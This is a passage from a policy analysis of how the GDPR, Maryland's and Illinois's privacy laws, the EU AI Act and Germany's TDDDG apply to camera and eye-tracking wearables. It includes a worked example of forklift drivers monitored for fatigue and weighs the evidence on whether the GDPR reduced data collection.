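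Others think the member states gave up too much of the original plan. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both Article 88c and the exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training. It also criticised the member states for removing a proposal to let a body other than the EDPB interpret what counts as personal data. Latvia's March comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) raised a different concern, that a special rule for AI undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality. This concern has some merit, because under such a rule a company could find it easier to justify using footage to train a neural network than using the same footage for an ordinary statistical analysis that reveals less.

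Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, but noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI rule. Both accounts may be right, since the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern cookies, trade secrets and a missing impact assessment.

Parliament's position is expected in February 2027, too late for the heads of state and government, who had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). In early October, Ströbele Romero described the camps in Parliament as still far apart (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

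A court may decide first whether glasses footage can be used to train AI. In the Amsterdam case, Dutch groups including the consumer organisation Consumentenbond are asking the court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The ruling is due by 24 December 2026 and will apply the GDPR as it stands.

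## Would these duties work as a model outside the EU, and what would have to be added?

By early 2022, 157 countries had data privacy laws (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, 2024), and many had followed the GDPR's example. Before copying purpose limitation and data minimisation for AI glasses, headsets and robots, legislators should ask whether the GDPR has made companies collect less data.

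### Did companies collect less after 2018?

The best evidence comes from the same study, which uses billing records from one of the largest cloud providers. Demirer and colleagues compared 16,281 firms that used only European data centres with 16,409 that used only American ones, allowing for differences in industry and earlier usage. Storage in the two groups followed the same trend until the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. In the second year after that, EU firms stored about 26% less than comparable US firms. (This is a difference in logarithms, and as an ordinary percentage it is about 23%.)

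The decline is relative to similar US firms. If a US firm's storage doubled from 100 to 200 terabytes, a similar EU firm's would have grown to about 155, so the EU firm may not have deleted anything. EU firms also did about 15% less computing, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that firms did more than delete files they never used.

The study is limited as evidence about sensor devices. It measures data in gigabytes, so it cannot show which data firms gave up. Motion data take up so little space that a headset maker could delete all its video, report a huge drop in storage and still recognise its customers by how they move. The sample also leaves out multinational firms such as Meta, Apple and Google.

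The decline was larger in manufacturing (40%) than in software (25%) or other services (18%). Demirer and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that manufacturers depend less on data. If that is right, companies that build AI assistants would cut back less than the average firm. The study also does not separate the effect of the two principles from that of the rest of the GDPR. In its model, firms store less because the GDPR makes data about 22% more expensive, for reasons that include security duties, record-keeping and the risk of fines.

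The other well-known study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47%. The remaining apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in new apps would reduce the benefit to consumers by 32% in the long run.

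Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns disputed the cause in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022). Google had begun to remove outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store showed no similar collapse, shrinking from 2.03 million to 1.96 million apps between the second and third quarters of 2018, roughly in line with its earlier decline.

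Developers on Apple's store also had to comply with the GDPR, so the store is not a true control group. But if the GDPR had removed a third of all apps, some of that loss should have been visible there. The GDPR probably drove out some apps. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect. Still, the claim that the GDPR caused the whole drop looks too strong.

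Together, the studies make it likely that the GDPR led firms to hold less data than they otherwise would have. They provide little evidence about gaze, motion or room data, and none about whether purpose limitation or data minimisation caused the difference.

### A limit tied to the service requested

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 ties data minimisation to what the consumer has asked for. It took effect on 1 October 2025, and Langham (2026) dates companies' obligations from 1 April 2026. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*, a company may collect personal data only if it is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide what the consumer has asked for. Collecting sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" for that service, and the company may never sell it.

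Under the GDPR, a company can name a purpose of its own, such as research into eye movements, and ask users for consent. Maryland's strict limit on collecting sensitive data applies even if the user consents, whereas other US states allow collection with consent, according to *Now in Effect*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* adds that a company cannot make unnecessary collection lawful by rewriting its privacy notice.

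The act is weaker on reuse. For ordinary personal data, the service-based limit covers only collection. A later use must be reasonably necessary for, or compatible with, the purposes the company disclosed, unless the consumer consents. If a company has disclosed that it trains models on photos from its glasses, it could therefore argue that it may train on a photo of a menu that the glasses took to translate it.

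Read literally, the wording would also bar a company from collecting any personal data about bystanders, because the service must be one "requested by the consumer to whom the personal data pertains" and a stranger on the street has requested nothing. But another section protects a company's ability to provide a service requested by "a consumer", who could be the wearer. An unnamed face also may not count as personal data, because the act covers only people who can "readily" be identified. The Attorney General and the courts would have to settle these questions.

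Maryland has already amended the act. Since 1 July 2026, under the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy* (2026), sensitive data has included data that a company infers. *Maryland Becomes First State to Ban Targeted Food Pricing* (2026), a commentary by the software vendor Sourcepoint, describes this as broader than any other state's rule on inferences. Colorado's rule, for example, covers inferences about health or religion but not location.

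### Rules for named kinds of data

Other US states regulate specific types of data. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the iris or retina, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a private company must tell the person in writing why it wants the data and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must delete the data once the purpose is fulfilled, and no later than three years after its last contact with the person.

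People can sue under the Illinois act without waiting for a regulator. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, although in 2024 Illinois limited each person to one award, however often a company had scanned them. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about recognising faces in photos. A company whose glasses compute a face template for every passer-by would need a written release from each, which makes the feature practically impossible. But the act's list of biometric identifiers does not include gaze direction, head movements or room scans.

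Laws on neural data show how much the wording of such a list affects what it covers. California and Colorado added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Connecticut did so in 2025. California's definition includes measurements of the central and peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Connecticut's includes only measurements of the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord.

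Suppose a wearer selects a button by moving a finger. A wristband that picks up the electrical signals behind the movement might be collecting neural data under California law, but not under Connecticut law. A camera that films the finger collects no neural data under either law, although the app gets the same information from both devices.

### Bans on a use and on a kind of device

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

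The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, but the AI Act defines that term more broadly than the GDPR does. Freshfields, a law firm, lists facial expressions, typing style and body posture as examples. Data can qualify even if nobody uses it to identify the person, so gaze would probably count. The ban also depends on whose emotions are tracked. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* explains that the ban prevents a call centre from tracking its employees' anger by voice, but not from tracking its customers' emotions.

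Section 8 of Germany's TDDDG, a law on data protection in telecommunications and digital services, bans devices that look like everyday objects and are intended to record people without their noticing. Unlike the GDPR's duty of data protection by design, the ban applies to manufacturers and shops even if they never receive a recording.

The ban's reach depends on whether it covers any device that can record unnoticed or only devices meant to do so. In a warning about smart toys, robot vacuums and smart glasses, the Bundesnetzagentur (2024), which enforces the ban, described it in terms of what a device can do. HateAid, quoted in MLex's *Ray-Ban Meta Smart Glasses target of criminal complaint in Germany* (2026), summarises the law as requiring that the device be "intended to film unnoticed". A test based on ability would cover practically all camera glasses with a weak recording light. If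 the test is intention, a manufacturer can cite the light as evidence that it did not mean the glasses for secret filming, which the regulator has so far accepted for Meta's glasses.

### A tired forklift driver

Suppose a warehouse gives its forklift drivers glasses with cameras facing the eyes. An assistant measures eyelid closure 120 times a second and calculates the share of each minute that the eyes are shut. If the share is too high, it warns the driver. Each calculation uses 7,200 readings, and an eight-hour shift produces about 3.5 million.

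Under the GDPR, the employer needs a legal basis other than consent, because employees often cannot freely refuse. Preventing collisions is a specific purpose, but the employer must also consider less intrusive measures, such as more breaks or a sensor that brakes the forklift before it reaches an obstacle. If these prevent accidents about as well, the employer may not collect the gaze data.

Even where an employer can justify monitoring drivers for tiredness, data minimisation affects how the glasses are designed. They can overwrite the readings every minute and warn only the driver. A supervisor who receives all 480 scores from a shift could use them to judge performance, which is a different purpose. In an office, where a tired employee endangers nobody, the employer would struggle to justify monitoring tiredness at all. It is uncertain whether tiredness counts as health data, but signs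 of a sleep disorder would.

Maryland's act would not help this driver, because it does not protect people acting in an employment context. The AI Act's ban would not help either. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices* (2025) explains that the Commission regards fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. A system designed to detect burnout or depression at work remains prohibited, because the Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly. Under the AI Act, the employer may therefore use the eyelid readings to conclude that a driver is tired, but not that the driver is burnt out.

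| Rule | Can the employer collect the gaze readings? | Can it infer fatigue? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only if milder measures do not work as well, and then with limits on storage and access | Only for a stated purpose such as preventing collisions |
| Maryland's act | Yes, because it excludes workers | Yes |
| Illinois's biometric act | Yes, unless the glasses also scan the iris | Yes |
| Neural data laws | Probably yes, because a camera does not measure nerve activity | Probably yes |
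| AI Act's emotion ban | Yes | Yes, but it may not infer anger or burnout |
| TDDDG, section 8 | Yes, if the drivers know about the cameras | Yes |

Only the GDPR can stop the collection in this case. The AI Act's ban can stop an inference, but the employer could still store every reading. The other four do not help the driver.

The results change when the same person buys such glasses for the drive home, because Maryland's act then applies. The Maryland General Assembly's *Article* on commercial law defines health data as data a company uses to identify someone's "physical or mental health status". Morgan Lewis' *Contextualizing Maryland's New Data Privacy Act* (2025) suggests that this may cover more than Connecticut's "condition or diagnosis". If tiredness is a health status, the provider may analyse the eyelids of drivers who asked for a drowsiness warning, but not those of other customers,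 even if they ticked a consent box. Maryland's rule can therefore be stricter than the GDPR for a private wearer, since the GDPR would let the provider ask those other customers for explicit consent.

### The case for copying the GDPR, and the case against

The forklift example shows the main advantage of an open standard. The GDPR does not mention eye tracking, but its principles apply to a gaze log as soon as someone can link it to a person. Legislators who instead list the types of data a law covers have to keep updating the list. Maryland changed its definition of sensitive data nine months after its act took effect, and a state law that covers neural data does not automatically cover gaze. The GDPR also requires the controller to show that it complies, which matters because a driver could never prove from the outside that a sensor is unnecessary.

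The most serious objection is that companies write their own purposes. A provider that aims for "the lowest possible error" can justify any amount of training data. Maryland's rule reduces this problem by starting from what the customer requested, but the company still describes the product. If it sells "an assistant that remembers your day", continuous recording becomes part of the service. The Attorney General's guidance refers to what a reasonable consumer would expect, which gives a court a standard for judging the company's description. Another country could add that test to the GDPR's wording.

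Enforcement is also slow. Five years after its first questions about Meta's camera glasses, the Irish authority has not published a decision on them. An open-ended standard makes delay more likely, because the authority has to gather evidence on what each function needs. Allowing private lawsuits, as Illinois does, would reduce the dependence on a single regulator. Such lawsuits work best for a clear rule, such as the duty to obtain a written release. If thousands of people could sue over whether a sampling rate is "necessary", companies might settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial.

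There is some evidence that small firms bear more of the cost. Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR raised the cost of data more for smaller firms than for larger ones. But data make up a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. That estimate leaves out fixed costs, which are hardest on start-ups. An assessment that costs €50,000 adds €500 to the price of each headset if a company sells 100, and five cents if it sells a million. Small firms also get fined. A quarter of the 1,730 published fines that Demirer and colleagues collected were below €2,000.

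### What another country could add

A country that starts from a consumer law like Maryland's would first have to include workers and say clearly how the law protects bystanders. A country that copies the GDPR would already cover both groups but could make purpose limitation and data minimisation more concrete.

Guidance for particular devices is the quickest way to do this. It saves small companies legal fees and can give examples, such as the one in European guidance of a weather app that does not need a car's position every second. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study on Benefits and Challenges to Freedom of Expression* (2026), on immersive technology, recommends clarifying existing law in non-binding texts before going further. In Australia, the Digital Platform Regulators Forum's *Examination of technology* (2025) concludes that current privacy and consumer laws can address harms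 from headsets where they apply, while the government considers reforms in other areas. But guidance can come late. The EDPB published its statement on smart glasses three years after the first Ray-Ban Meta model went on sale, and companies may still dispute it in court.

Legislators could also fix some default settings. The GDPR requires protective defaults but leaves the company to argue about what is necessary. A statute could say that glasses delete an image after answering a question, that training is off until the wearer turns it on, and that apps receive the button the wearer selects but not the gaze data. Rules about a single device or function have precedents. Kentucky restricted the software that smart TVs use to recognise what people are watching, according to Sourcepoint. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) calls for clear limits on recording, similar to those for dashcams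 and body cameras, and for visible marking of the cameras on smart glasses.

Fixed defaults are easy to check, but they can be wrong for some people. Someone with memory loss may want the glasses to keep images, and some apps work better with rough gaze data. Users should therefore be able to change most defaults for their own data. A default that protects bystanders, such as covering their faces before images are uploaded, should be harder to switch off, perhaps with an exception for blind wearers.

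Technical standards suit anything that a laboratory can measure. A standard could set the brightness of a recording light and the angle from which people must be able to see it, and require the camera to stop if someone covers the light during a video. The Dutch and Hamburg tests found failures on these points without access to any company's servers. A standard could also require headsets to offer apps a coarse version of gaze data. But large manufacturers tend to have more staff to send to standards committees, so a regulator would have to make sure that the standard does more than describe their current products.

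Such standards could support a rule the EU has already adopted. The Cyber Resilience Act, which is due to apply in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers of connected products to ensure that each product processes only the data necessary for its intended purpose. This duty applies even to a robot maker that never sees its customers' recordings, whom the GDPR's design duty may not cover. But the manufacturer defines the intended purpose, so a standard would have to specify what data common functions need.
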